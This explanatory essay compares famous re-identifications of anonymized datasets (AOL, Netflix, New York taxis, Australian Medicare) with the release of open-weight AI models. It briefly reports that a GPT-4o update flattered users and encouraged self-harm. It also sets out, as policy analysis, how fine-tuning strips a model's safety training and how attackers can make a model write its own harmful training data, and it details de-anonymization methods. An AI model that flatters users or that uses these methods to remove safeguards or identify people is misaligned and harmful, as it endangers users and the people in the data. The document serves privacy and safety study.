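# What failed data anonymization teaches about releasing open model weights

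## Anonymized data and open model weights: what is released and what protects it

Anonymization means altering a dataset about people so that they should no longer be identifiable. Hospitals, statistical offices and internet companies have relied on it for decades to share records with researchers or the public. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Before publishing one, the developer usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In both cases, the publisher releases a file it cannot take back, and safety depends largely on a protection inside the file, which anyone with a copy can attack for as long as they like.

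Anonymization has failed in some famous cases, including the search logs AOL published in 2006 and the film ratings Netflix published the same year. Whether the protections on open-weight models will also fail depends on how the two kinds of protection work, and they are less alike than a brief comparison suggests.

### Records, quasi-identifiers and matching

Suppose a clinic wants to share the file below with researchers. The patients are invented. Names are direct identifiers, meaning values that point to a person without other information, so the clinic deletes the first column before sharing the file.

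| Name (deleted) | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna Berg | 1961 | F | 4021 | Asthma |
| Carl Lund | 1978 | M | 4021 | Depression |
| Eva Holm | 1978 | F | 4023 | Diabetes |
| Nils Dahl | 1961 | M | 4023 | Back pain |

In the remaining data, two patients share each birth year, each sex and each postcode, so no single value singles anyone out. Combining any two of these details does, since only one patient is, for example, a man born in 1978. Details that name nobody alone but can single someone out in combination are called quasi-identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog.

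An attacker still needs a name. Suppose a chess club posts its membership list online, and one entry is Carl Lund, male, born in 1978, postcode 4021. The list is auxiliary information, meaning anything an attacker knows from outside the released dataset and can match against it. The attacker joins the rows that agree on the columns the two files share, which puts Carl's name next to "Depression". Identifying the person a record describes in this way is called re-identification. Database administrators call the matching step an inner join, and the legal scholar Paul Ohm points out in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) that beginners' textbooks teach it. The match is certain only if the attacker already knows that Carl went to the clinic, or if no other man born in 1978 lives in postcode 4021, which can't be assumed in a real population.

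The clinic has two simple defences. The first is to suppress columns, which means deleting them. Deleting birth year, sex and postcode protects Carl, but researchers can then no longer tell whether asthma is more common in one district than another. The second is to generalize, which means making values coarser. Shortening both postcodes to 402 doesn't help here, because birth year and sex still single out every patient. If the clinic also replaces the birth years with "1960–1979", only sex is left to match on, and somebody looking for Carl learns only that his diagnosis is depression or back pain. Ohm writes that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". That claim is only about perfect anonymity, and a data holder may reasonably settle for less.

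Ohm also gave the usual practice its name, release-and-forget. The data holder alters the records, releases them to the public, another organisation or another department, and does not try to track what happens to them. Ohm's criticism is limited to this practice. It does not cover publishing only totals, answering researchers' questions without giving them the records, or differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is published.

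Some specialists objected that Ohm had drawn broad conclusions from a few badly protected datasets. Ohm replied that the organisations involved were sophisticated, and that even if every data handler learned to do better, it would be too late to protect data already shared. The point about timing applies most directly to model weights, because it holds however good the average anonymization is.

Regulators now recognize that data can stop being anonymous over time. The EDPB considers data anonymous when the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. That likelihood typically rises as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available, and if it rises far enough, the data become personal again. Whether data are anonymous also depends on who holds them. An independent research institute may be unable to identify the patients in a set of records, while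 the hospital that supplied the records could do so immediately.

### Weights, safety training and filters

A language model is a mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output follows the patterns in the training text. Developers choose how much of a model to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a range of options, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs (which let outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), to downloadable weights, with or without the training data and code.

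After the main training run, the developer usually does safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended. In a common version, the developer supplies example requests with the desired responses, and training on each example adjusts the weights slightly to make that response more likely. This is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who has the weights can run the same procedure with examples of the opposite behavior. Modifying a released model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities, by fine-tuning or otherwise, is called tampering.

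Developers that run a model on their own servers add a second layer of protection. One program checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the response before it reaches the user. These filters are separate software that the weights don't need, so somebody who downloads the weights can simply run them without the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call this trivial. They add that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

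The same researchers illustrate the difference in control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights, which have been downloaded over three million times a month.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that tampering with the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, so there is no obvious reason for the framework to exaggerate the problem. It also explains at length why developers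 publish weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or study its internals in ways that an API does not allow.

### Four claims to test

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, imagine a public agency that publishes a dataset and a company that publishes model weights. Each has tested its release against the attacks known at the time. A few years later somebody publishes a stronger attack, and neither can withdraw anything. Their worry is personal data leaking out of the weights, not misuse of what the model can do, but the sequence is the one that anonymization is supposed to have followed. With the reaction of data holders added, it breaks into four claims:

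1. At release, the holder judges the protection adequate against known attacks.
2. Later, a new technique or new auxiliary information defeats it.
3. Nobody can recall or repair the existing copies.
4. Holders then move to controlled access, letting approved users work with the material under conditions without publishing it to everyone.

For models, the evidence on claim 1 is what developers wrote when they published. A developer fits the pattern if it tested the safeguards against known attacks and declared them good enough, but not if it expects the safeguards to fail and publishes because the model still seems tolerable without them. OpenAI took a step toward the second approach with its gpt-oss models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach high capability thresholds. This kind of judgement depends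 on what the model can do rather than on how long its refusals last.

It is still a judgement from tests, and an attack may fail only because the test was weak. For re-identification, Brännvall and colleagues show that if a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, a tester should expect one flag among 1,000 records even when nothing leaks, so a real leak affecting a few people would not stand out.

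Claim 2 requires that safeguards fail some time after release. The clearest support would be a safeguard that withstood serious attacks at release and was later broken by a new method. Safeguards that fail on the first day to well-known methods may be worse for safety, but that is a different failure from the one in the data cases, and it has a different remedy, since the developer could have found the weakness by testing. Safeguards that keep holding would count directly against the claim. The best candidate is pretraining data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than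 safeguards added after training did. Casper and colleagues report mixed results overall, including one attempt at filtering on gpt-oss that was ineffective. Another candidate is tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards hard to undo.

Hardly anyone disputes the recall half of claim 3, but how much it matters is an open question. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to determined ones. Developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Evidence that takedowns sharply reduce actual use, or that people abandon old models once better ones appear, would make the claim matter less in practice. A medical record does not become obsolete in this way, because it stays true of the same person.

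Claim 4 would gain support if developers restricted access because earlier releases went wrong. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) already draws the parallel in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, suggesting that some weights might one day go only to verified users, much as access to medical databases is restricted. Such proposals are weak evidence because they show what some people want, not what developers do. It would count against the claim if developers kept publishing weights openly while knowing that stripped copies circulate. If a company stops publishing weights in order to sell access, that is not evidence either way.

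### Where the correspondence is loose

The claims assume that the parts of one case map onto the parts of the other. Some do so better than others.

| Anonymized data | Open-weight model | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published dataset | Published weights | Close: anyone can copy and examine either one without limit |
| Record about a person | Capability in the weights | Loose: a record is a fact about one person, while a capability is general and often useful |
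| Deleting or coarsening values | Safety training | Loose: deletion removes information, while safety training can leave the capability in place |
| Auxiliary information | Fine-tuning data | Loose: the first has to be true and about the right people, while an attacker can invent the second |
| Person harmed: someone in the dataset | Person harmed: a third party | Loose: the third party need have no connection to the model |

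Two of the loose rows differ in opposite ways, since open weights look easier to attack than anonymized records but a successful attack does less immediate harm. Re-identification requires auxiliary information, such as an outside list of names, which is often scarce. Fine-tuning data is easier to get. Tse and colleagues cite research in which attackers prompted the safety-trained model itself to write the harmful examples. As for harm, Carl loses his privacy as soon as somebody matches his name to a diagnosis. Somebody who has removed a model's refusals has not yet hurt anyone, and may still lack the skill, materials or intent to do so. The model may also add little to what other tools already offer, and this question of marginal risk has no close equivalent in the data cases.

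Filtering pretraining data is the closest counterpart to deleting a column from a dataset, since both remove the hazardous material itself. The match is imperfect because a user can give the missing information to a filtered model in the prompt or through a search tool.

### A different lesson from the same history

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) use anonymization as a case study for AI transparency and argue for openness. They start from the principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a secure system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Over decades, computer security specialists came to agree that secrecy about a design tends to hide its flaws from the people who would fix them.

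Hall and colleagues say anonymization went the same way. Researchers had doubted the techniques for years, but data holders took the risk seriously only after outsiders demonstrated attacks that worked. Researchers then developed norms for handling compromised datasets ethically, differential privacy gave them a precise way to reason about some of the risks, and organisations now appear less likely to publish data that would be harmful if re-identified. The account is brief, and Hall and colleagues do not measure any of these changes. They acknowledge in a parenthesis that nobody could undo the publication of the data.

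People in the released datasets lost privacy in the process of showing that anonymization could fail, and this was avoidable. A data holder could have published its anonymization method, applied it to invented records and invited attacks on those. It is harder to study models without releasing the real thing, because some research on a model's internals requires the weights themselves. In this respect, the case for openness is stronger for models than it was for data.

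Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the vendor time to fix it and then publish, which works because the fix reaches users. The comparison with open weights is also weaker here, because a developer that learns of a flaw in published weights can build a better next model but cannot fix the copies people already hold. Hall and colleagues do not address this difficulty directly. On misuse, they point to encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which security researchers defended even though criminals use them too. They call the parallel limited and say the right answer depends on context.

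## Case reports: published datasets that were later re-identified

We can check claim 2, that something new defeats the protection some time after release, against five well-known cases. In each, the first successful attack came soon after release, five days later at the earliest and somewhat over a year and a half later at the latest. Only the attack on Netflix's ratings needed a new technique.

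### Massachusetts hospital records, 1997

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, with names deleted. It left in ZIP code, date of birth and sex so researchers could run statistical analyses, as Desfontaines recounts in *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. William Weld, then the governor, assured the public that the patients' privacy was safe.

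Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for Weld's record. Sweeney knew that Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for $20. In Paul Ohm's account, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code. Sweeney found the record by simply matching columns, as described earlier, and sent the governor's medical records to his office. Weld had been hospitalized on 18 May 1996 after collapsing at a graduation ceremony, and Sweeney made the match in 1997, so anonymization protected his record for less than 20 months.

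Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, disputes that the voter list proved the match. The list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people. It could show that Weld was the only registered man with his birth date in his ZIP code, but an unregistered man might have shared both. Barth-Jones puts the chance that the match was right at 62% to 66%. The lower figure is based on the 174 fifty-year-old men whom the 2000 census counted in the ZIP code. Each of the other 173 had a 364/365 chance of having a different birthday from Weld's, so the chance that all of them did is (364/365)^173, or about 62%.

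This estimate is probably too low. It counts all 173 men as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's figures, about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. That would leave about 61 men who had not been ruled out, and a chance of about 85% that the match was right. The objection still holds, since 85% is not certainty, but it is weaker.

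Barth-Jones also points out that Weld was an unusually easy target. Newspapers had named the hospital that treated the governor and reported that doctors gave him a stress test, diagnosed influenza and sent him home the next day. Anyone who had read this could have picked out his record without a voter list. An attacker would usually not know whether a randomly chosen person worked for the state or had been in hospital at all.

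The critique mostly changes which auxiliary information identified Weld. News reports are auxiliary information too, and deleting Weld's name did not protect the record against them. Barth-Jones accepts that full birth dates combined with ZIP codes expose too many people, and estimates that about 29% of Cambridge residents could plausibly have been matched if they had also been in the hospital file. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Sweeney later making a fairly modest claim for the example, that any unique combination found in both a named and an unnamed dataset can be the basis for re-identification. That claim survives the critique, but the popular version, in which $20 was enough to name a patient with certainty, does not.

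The lasting response was a set of US health privacy rules that took effect in 2003. Their standard method for de-identifying data keeps only the year of a birth date and normally only the first three digits of a ZIP code. The rules made later datasets much harder to match, but could not change the copies researchers already had.

### AOL search logs, August 2006

AOL posted about 20 million web searches for researchers to use, made by about 658,000 subscribers over three months. It replaced each account name with a number but used the same number for all of a person's searches, and people search for their own towns, relatives and neighborhoods.

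Reporters at *The New York Times* needed only the search logs and a phone book to identify user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (Battelle, 2006) reproduces passages describing the searches that led them to her, which were for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Arnold recognized the searches when a reporter read some of them to her, so this is one of the few cases in which the person has confirmed the match.

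AOL's release is usually dated 4 August, but *AOL apologizes for release of user search data* (Farber, 2006), a CNET article of 7 August forwarded to a mailing list, reports that AOL posted the file ten days before the article. The *Times* story is dated 9 August, so it appeared between five and twelve days after the release.

AOL had deleted the file by 7 August, before the story came out, but this did not help Arnold. Geist (2006) noted the next day in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* that the data were still publicly accessible online. Other people had copied them, and mirror sites kept them available for years.

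### Netflix Prize ratings, 2006

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, announced a $1 million prize for improving its film recommendations. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. Each entry had a subscriber number, a film, a score from one to five stars and a date.

Netflix deleted the names, released less than a tenth of its data and, it said, altered some of the ratings. It told the public that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably could not reliably find themselves in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, checked this by asking acquaintances for their rating histories, and found two of them in the released data. Netflix had changed at most 1 of the first person's 306 ratings and 5 of the second's 229. Altering many more would have made the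 data unfit for the contest.

An attacker normally knows much less than a full history, and knows it roughly. A colleague might mention a few films over lunch. Ordinary matching copes badly with this, because hundreds of subscribers have rated almost any given film and one misremembered date rules out the right person. Narayanan and Shmatikov instead scored every record in the file for how well it fitted the attacker's knowledge:

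1. For each film the attacker knows about, look for it in the record. If it is there, add points for how close the stars and the date are. The points shrink gradually with the size of the error, on a scale of 1.5 stars for ratings and 30 days for dates.
2. Multiply the points by a weight, which is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film. Rare films therefore count for more.
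3. Add up the results. A film missing from the record contributes nothing, but does not rule the record out.
4. Compare the best score with the second best. Accept the match only if the gap is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose a manager overhears an employee, Ines, talking about three films and looks for her in a file of five invented records. The manager has misunderstood her remark about one of the films, a comedy that she never rated.

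| | Blockbuster (100,000 raters) | Documentary (50 raters) | Comedy (5,000 raters) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's notes | 5 stars, 1 March | 4 stars, 10 March | 3 stars, 20 March | |
| Record A (Ines) | 5 stars, 4 March | 4 stars, 16 March | not rated | 0.63 |
| Record B | 5 stars, 1 March | not rated | not rated | 0.17 |
| Record C | 4 stars, 31 March | not rated | not rated | 0.08 |
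| Record D | not rated | not rated | 3 stars, 18 June | 0.12 |
| Record E | not rated | not rated | not rated | 0 |

With natural logarithms, the documentary has a weight of 0.26 and the blockbuster 0.09. Record B matches the manager's notes on the blockbuster perfectly but scores only 0.17, while the documentary alone gives record A 0.46, even though its date is six days off. The gap between A and B is 0.46, about 2.1 standard deviations, so the manager accepts the match and can read everything else Ines rated. If Netflix had left Ines out of the file, B would have come first, but only about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of D, and the manager would have concluded that Ines was not there. Checking the gap matters because Netflix had released only a sample, which might not have included Ines.

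Given eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates that could be off by up to 14 days, the method singled out 99% of records in the real file. With two ratings and dates up to three days off, it singled out 68%. An attacker without any dates could still identify 84% of subscribers from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if only six of the eight were right.

A short calculation shows why so few films are enough. Suppose a wrong record agrees with any one known rating one time in ten. Of 480,189 records, about 48,000 would agree on one film and 4,800 on two, and the expected number that agree on eight is about 0.005. If the file were ten times as large, an attacker would need only one more film. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove more generally that the number of facts an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the number of records. The real ratings were also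 so spread out that, for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the file was even half similar.

These success rates come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the attacker's knowledge from the released records and added noise to it. The rates therefore measure how distinctive the records are, not how easily an attacker could learn eight of a person's ratings. A colleague or relative could easily learn that many, but collecting them for half a million people would be hard.

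Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), using only a few dozen users because the site's terms restricted automated collection. Two users matched strongly. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up for one and 15 for the other. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidence. From one of the records, they inferred the person's political views, which the public reviews did not reveal. An editor's note at KDnuggets (2007) observed that two matches were far from exposing every subscriber. That is a fair comment on the IMDb test, but it does not address the case of the colleague over lunch.

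The first version of their paper, *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, dates from October 2006, the same month as the release. Netflix still announced a second contest in August 2009, with demographic data added. Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* warned that sex, ZIP code and age would make matching easier, and that a law on video rental records let customers claim at least $2,500 for each violation.

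Customers filed a class action against Netflix on 17 December 2009, as Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009) reports. One plaintiff, a lesbian mother, sued as "Jane Doe". The plaintiffs argued in their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that their ratings had become "a permanent public record on the Internet". Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had also raised concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and dropped the contest, according to its statement in Digital Media Wire. It told the commission that it would release any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use, as Mithal (2010) records in the letter closing the inquiry.

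Cancelling the second dataset protected the customers who would have been in it, but not the 480,189 people in the first. The cancellation also took more than three years and legal pressure, so a published attack alone was not enough to move Netflix toward controlled access.

### New York taxi trips, 2014

In March 2014 Chris Whong, an open-data advocate, requested trip records from New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission under the state's freedom of information law. The commission gave him the times, places and fares of 173 million trips. To hide the drivers' identities, it had put each taxi and licence number through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of apparently random characters.

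Although hash functions are hard to reverse, anyone could recover the taxi and licence numbers by hashing all of the roughly 24 million possible values and looking up the results. Pandurangan, a software developer, realized this after a Reddit user wondered how one driver could have made so many trips. That driver's hash was the hash of the digit zero, which showed that the commission had hashed the numbers directly. Whong put the data online on 16 June, and Pandurangan published the flaw on 21 June, according to Gotham Gazette's *TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession*.

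The commission could easily have prevented this. *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (Schneier, 2014) noted that the commission had not mixed long random strings into the numbers before hashing them, and that the technique for undoing such hashes was not new. Assigning each driver a random number unrelated to the licence would also have worked.

The exact time and place of a pickup can single out a trip, so better numbering would not have protected the passengers. By October 2014, MetaFilter's *Taxis, Rainbows and Stars* (2014) was discussing an essay that traced individual passengers in the data. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* used the data to look up famous people's rides. The commission promised to improve its process, but it had no public copy of its own to withdraw. Whong had already posted the files, and another volunteer had offered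 to host them in smaller, easier-to-download pieces.

### Australian Medicare and pharmaceutical records, 2016

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published billing records for a random 10% of the people in Medicare, the public health insurance system. The records covered medical services from 1984 to 2014 and prescriptions from 2003 to 2014. *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), a report by the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, puts the dataset at about 2.5 million people and 3 billion lines.

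The department had taken more care than AOL or the taxi commission. It encrypted the ID numbers of patients and health providers, gave only the year of birth, and merged locations into four large regions. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days and removed rare treatments and everyone over 100.

The encryption of provider numbers failed first. The department had used each number as the starting point for a pseudorandom number generator, a program that always produces the same output from the same starting point. It had also published a description of the method, which allowed Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague to guess the generator and reverse it (*Health Data in an Open World*, 2017). Standard encryption would have prevented this. They alerted the government on 8 September, and the department took the file down the same day, after about 1,500 downloads. They later learned that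 people on Twitter had discussed the weakness weeks before.

They then found patients without decrypting anything. They collected dates of childbirth, operations and sports injuries from news stories and Wikipedia, and used them to run 43 searches of the file. Seven searches gave a unique match, and they considered three or four of these likely to be right. They couldn't be certain because the file covered only a sample of the population, so a person who is unique in the file may not be unique in the country. For example, a search based on a politician's reported tuberculosis matched a single man of the right age, but national statistics showed four tuberculosis tests in that state, age range and period, and the match turned out to be false.

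More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique pattern of childbirths even after the 14-day shifts. Shifts of up to 90 days would still have left over 9,000 women with unique patterns, and would have seriously damaged many studies of pregnancy.

The privacy commissioner concluded that providers were "reasonably identifiable" under Australian law but patients were not, because matching them took a lot of work and the matches were hard to confirm. The researchers disputed this in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), saying that they had confidently re-identified several patients. The commissioner accepted in a footnote that a few re-identifications probably occurred, so the dispute is mainly about how much risk the law tolerates.

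The researchers reported the patient matches in December, three months after the department took the file down. The withdrawal stopped new downloads but did not remove the copies people already had.

### New techniques and careless protection

AOL could have found its problem by reading a few users' searches, and the taxi commission could have found its own by asking a competent programmer. The encryption of Australian provider numbers was a similar failure, because people outside the government spotted the weakness from the description alone. In all three cases, the protection was inadequate on the day of release, and the remedy would have been a better review before publication.

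The Massachusetts case is less clear-cut because, although matching two lists required no new technique, the risk of combining birth dates with ZIP codes was much less familiar before Sweeney demonstrated it. Australia's patient records were vulnerable to a kind of attack that had been publicly known for a decade.

In the remaining case, Netflix, a reviewer who tried the standard attacks might well have passed the dataset. Narayanan and Shmatikov cite earlier work that linked films mentioned in the forum of MovieLens, a recommendation service, to users' ratings. That attack used 29 ratings per user on average and failed if the attacker's information was imprecise, while their own method needed between two and eight ratings and tolerated mistakes. A careful reviewer in 2006 might therefore have foreseen the danger without being able to measure it.

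### Failures that get written up and releases that do not

These cases cannot show how often anonymized releases fail, because researchers and journalists write about the datasets that were re-identified, not the ones that stayed online for years without incident. Adding more failures, such as those involving genomic data or the interview transcripts that Anthropic published, would not give a rate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* reasonably objects to treating Sweeney's work as a case against de-identification in general.

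The choice of targets adds to the problem. A governor, celebrities and professional athletes are easier to find than most people because so much about them is already public.

Some failures probably also go unreported. Culnane and colleagues point out that a private health insurer could have matched the Australian records to its own customers by comparing yearly payment totals, and might never have told anyone. The Australian government proposed a bill that would have made it a crime to re-identify people in data it had published, with no general exemption for researchers. The bill did not pass, but such a law could have made failures look rarer by discouraging the people who report them.

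### Time from release to break

Brännvall and colleagues describe a scenario in which a stronger attack appears a few years after release. All five of these datasets were re-identified sooner. Mithal's letter can give the impression that Netflix's dataset lasted that long, because it places the research after the first contest, but the first version of the paper came out almost three years before the contest ended. These cases are weak support for claim 2, because most of the protections were inadequate from the start rather than becoming so over time.

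The lags also depend on when someone with the necessary skill decided to look. The Australian department had based its encryption on an approach used since 2005 for a smaller dataset, which went only to approved research organisations. The researchers broke the encryption within 38 days of open publication. A dataset may therefore go a long time without a reported attack only because few people have it.

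| Dataset | Release | First reported break | Lag | New technique needed? | What happened to the copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts hospital records | After 18 May 1996 | 1997 | Under 20 months | No | Later rules covered new releases only |
| AOL search logs | 28 July to 4 August 2006 | 9 August 2006 | 5 to 12 days | No | AOL deleted the file within days; mirror sites kept it |
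| Netflix ratings | 2 October 2006 | October 2006 | Under a month | Yes | Netflix cancelled the second release; the first was already out |
| New York taxi trips | 16 June 2014 (to one requester in March) | 21 June 2014 | 5 days | No | Volunteers were already sharing the files |
| Australian records: providers | 1 August 2016 | 8 September 2016 | 38 days | No | Offline the same day, after about 1,500 downloads |
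| Australian records: patients | 1 August 2016 | December 2016 | About 4 months | No | The file had already been offline for three months |

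## Measurement studies: how often re-identification succeeds

Studies of re-identification measure three things: how many people are unique in a dataset, how many of them an attacker can match to a name, and how many of those matches somebody has confirmed. Critics and defenders of anonymization often quote one of these numbers as if it were another.

Many more records can be unique than an attacker can correctly re-identify. *De-Identification of Personal Information* (Garfinkel 2015) describes a test for the US health department in which researchers tried to match 15,000 hospital records to a commercial marketing list. The records had been de-identified under the privacy rules that followed the Weld case. By sex, age and three-digit ZIP code, 216 of the patients were unique. Fewer than 30 of those had a unique counterpart on the list, and the hospital confirmed only 2 matches. The success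 rate is usually quoted as 0.013%, but the list covered only about a third of the patients, and among those the rate was about 0.04%. Reporting only the 216 unique patients would have overstated the number of successful re-identifications about a hundredfold.

### Unique people

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that handled the connection. The researchers drew a few of these hour-and-antenna pairs from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained them all. Four pairs were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would leave about four fifths as many people unique.

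The share of people who can be singled out depends on how much they use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four location points were enough to single out nearly 75% of users in Shenzhen, where a smaller share of users made frequent calls than in the United States. Making a dataset ten times larger added little protection in another study. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three points singled out 98% of people in a file of 100,000 and 93% in a file of a million.

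Nobody in these studies matched a trace to a name. To do that, an attacker has to know where someone was on several occasions.

Data holders often publish only a sample, so a record that uniquely matches a person may belong to someone else, as in the tuberculosis case in the Australian records. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, measured how much doubt sampling leaves. They fitted a statistical model to the sample to estimate how common each combination of attributes is in the whole population. If each person has probability p of fitting a combination, the chance that someone who fits it is the only one among n people is (1 − p)^(n − 1), the same calculation that Barth-Jones used for Weld's birthday. In a country of 330 million, that chance is about 4% for a combination that fits one person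 in 100 million and 97% for one that fits one person in ten billion.

Each added attribute makes p smaller, so the doubt disappears quickly. Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations, and it separated unique people from the rest well, scoring 0.84 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This is a strong argument against relying on sampling, but the attacker would need to know all 15 attributes, and both the attacker's information and the file would have to be error-free.

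### Matches and chance in the US census

The US Census Bureau tested whether people could be re-identified from its published 2010 census tables, many of which gave counts for single city blocks. Staff worked backwards from the tables to 309 million individual records that would produce them, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to a 2021 court declaration by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, the reconstructed records agreed exactly with the confidential ones for 46% of the population, and for 71% if ages could be a year off. Staff then matched the reconstructed records to commercial lists of names, which produced 138 million matches. The confidential records confirmed 52 million of these, covering 17% of the population. An outsider would have had the other 86 million wrong matches mixed in with the right ones.

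Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never checked how well guessing would do. Suppose 0.65% of the population are 34-year-old women. The chance that a block of 100 people includes at least one is 1 − 0.9935^100, or 48%. In a block of 300 it is 86%. A made-up resident will therefore often match a real one. Ruggles and Van Riper estimated that random ages and sexes would match someone in the right block about 53% of the time. If the guesser also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% would match on age, sex, race and ethnicity, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

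Guessing the most common race fails, however, for people who differ from their neighbors. Abowd and colleagues (2023) replied with results for this group in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They examined 3.4 million people who lived in blocks that an attacker can reconstruct perfectly from the tables, were unique in their block, and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity correctly 95% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper are right that the 46% figure is weak evidence, but chance does not explain the result for these 3.4 million people.

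### Fourteen published attacks

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that re-identified people. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records, and 34% in health data. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 5% to 48% for all attacks and 0% to 74% for health data.

I would not put much weight on the average even without those intervals.

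The overall re-identification rate combines an attack on 20 cancer registry records, which identified 18, with the AOL case, which counts as 1 success in 657,000 although the reporters wrote about only one person. Such a rate depends mostly on how many people the attackers tried to find.

Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met existing de-identification standards. One was the health department's test. The other compared a sample of UK census records with a household survey and found 219 unique matches, 8 of which the review lists as confirmed. Most of the famous failures, including the Massachusetts and Netflix files, would not have met the US standard.

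Two tests are too few to show that the standards work, and El Emam and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient either way. Unpublished attacks could move the average success rate in either direction. They calculate that 23 unpublished studies with a 10% success rate would lower it significantly, but attackers with bad motives have reason to keep their successes quiet. The reviewers also had an interest in the question. In *Correction* (2015), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification.

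### The dispute over what the numbers mean

The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz (2011), in *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, argued that privacy advocates had weighed a mostly hypothetical harm against the real benefits of public research data. She knew of no case in which someone had maliciously re-identified people in a research dataset. Cavoukian and Castro (2014), in *Big Data and Innovation, Setting the Record Straight*, similarly complained that commentators had turned narrow research findings into the claim that de-identification does not work. They pointed out that a record in the phone study could be unique without anyone having identified the person it described.

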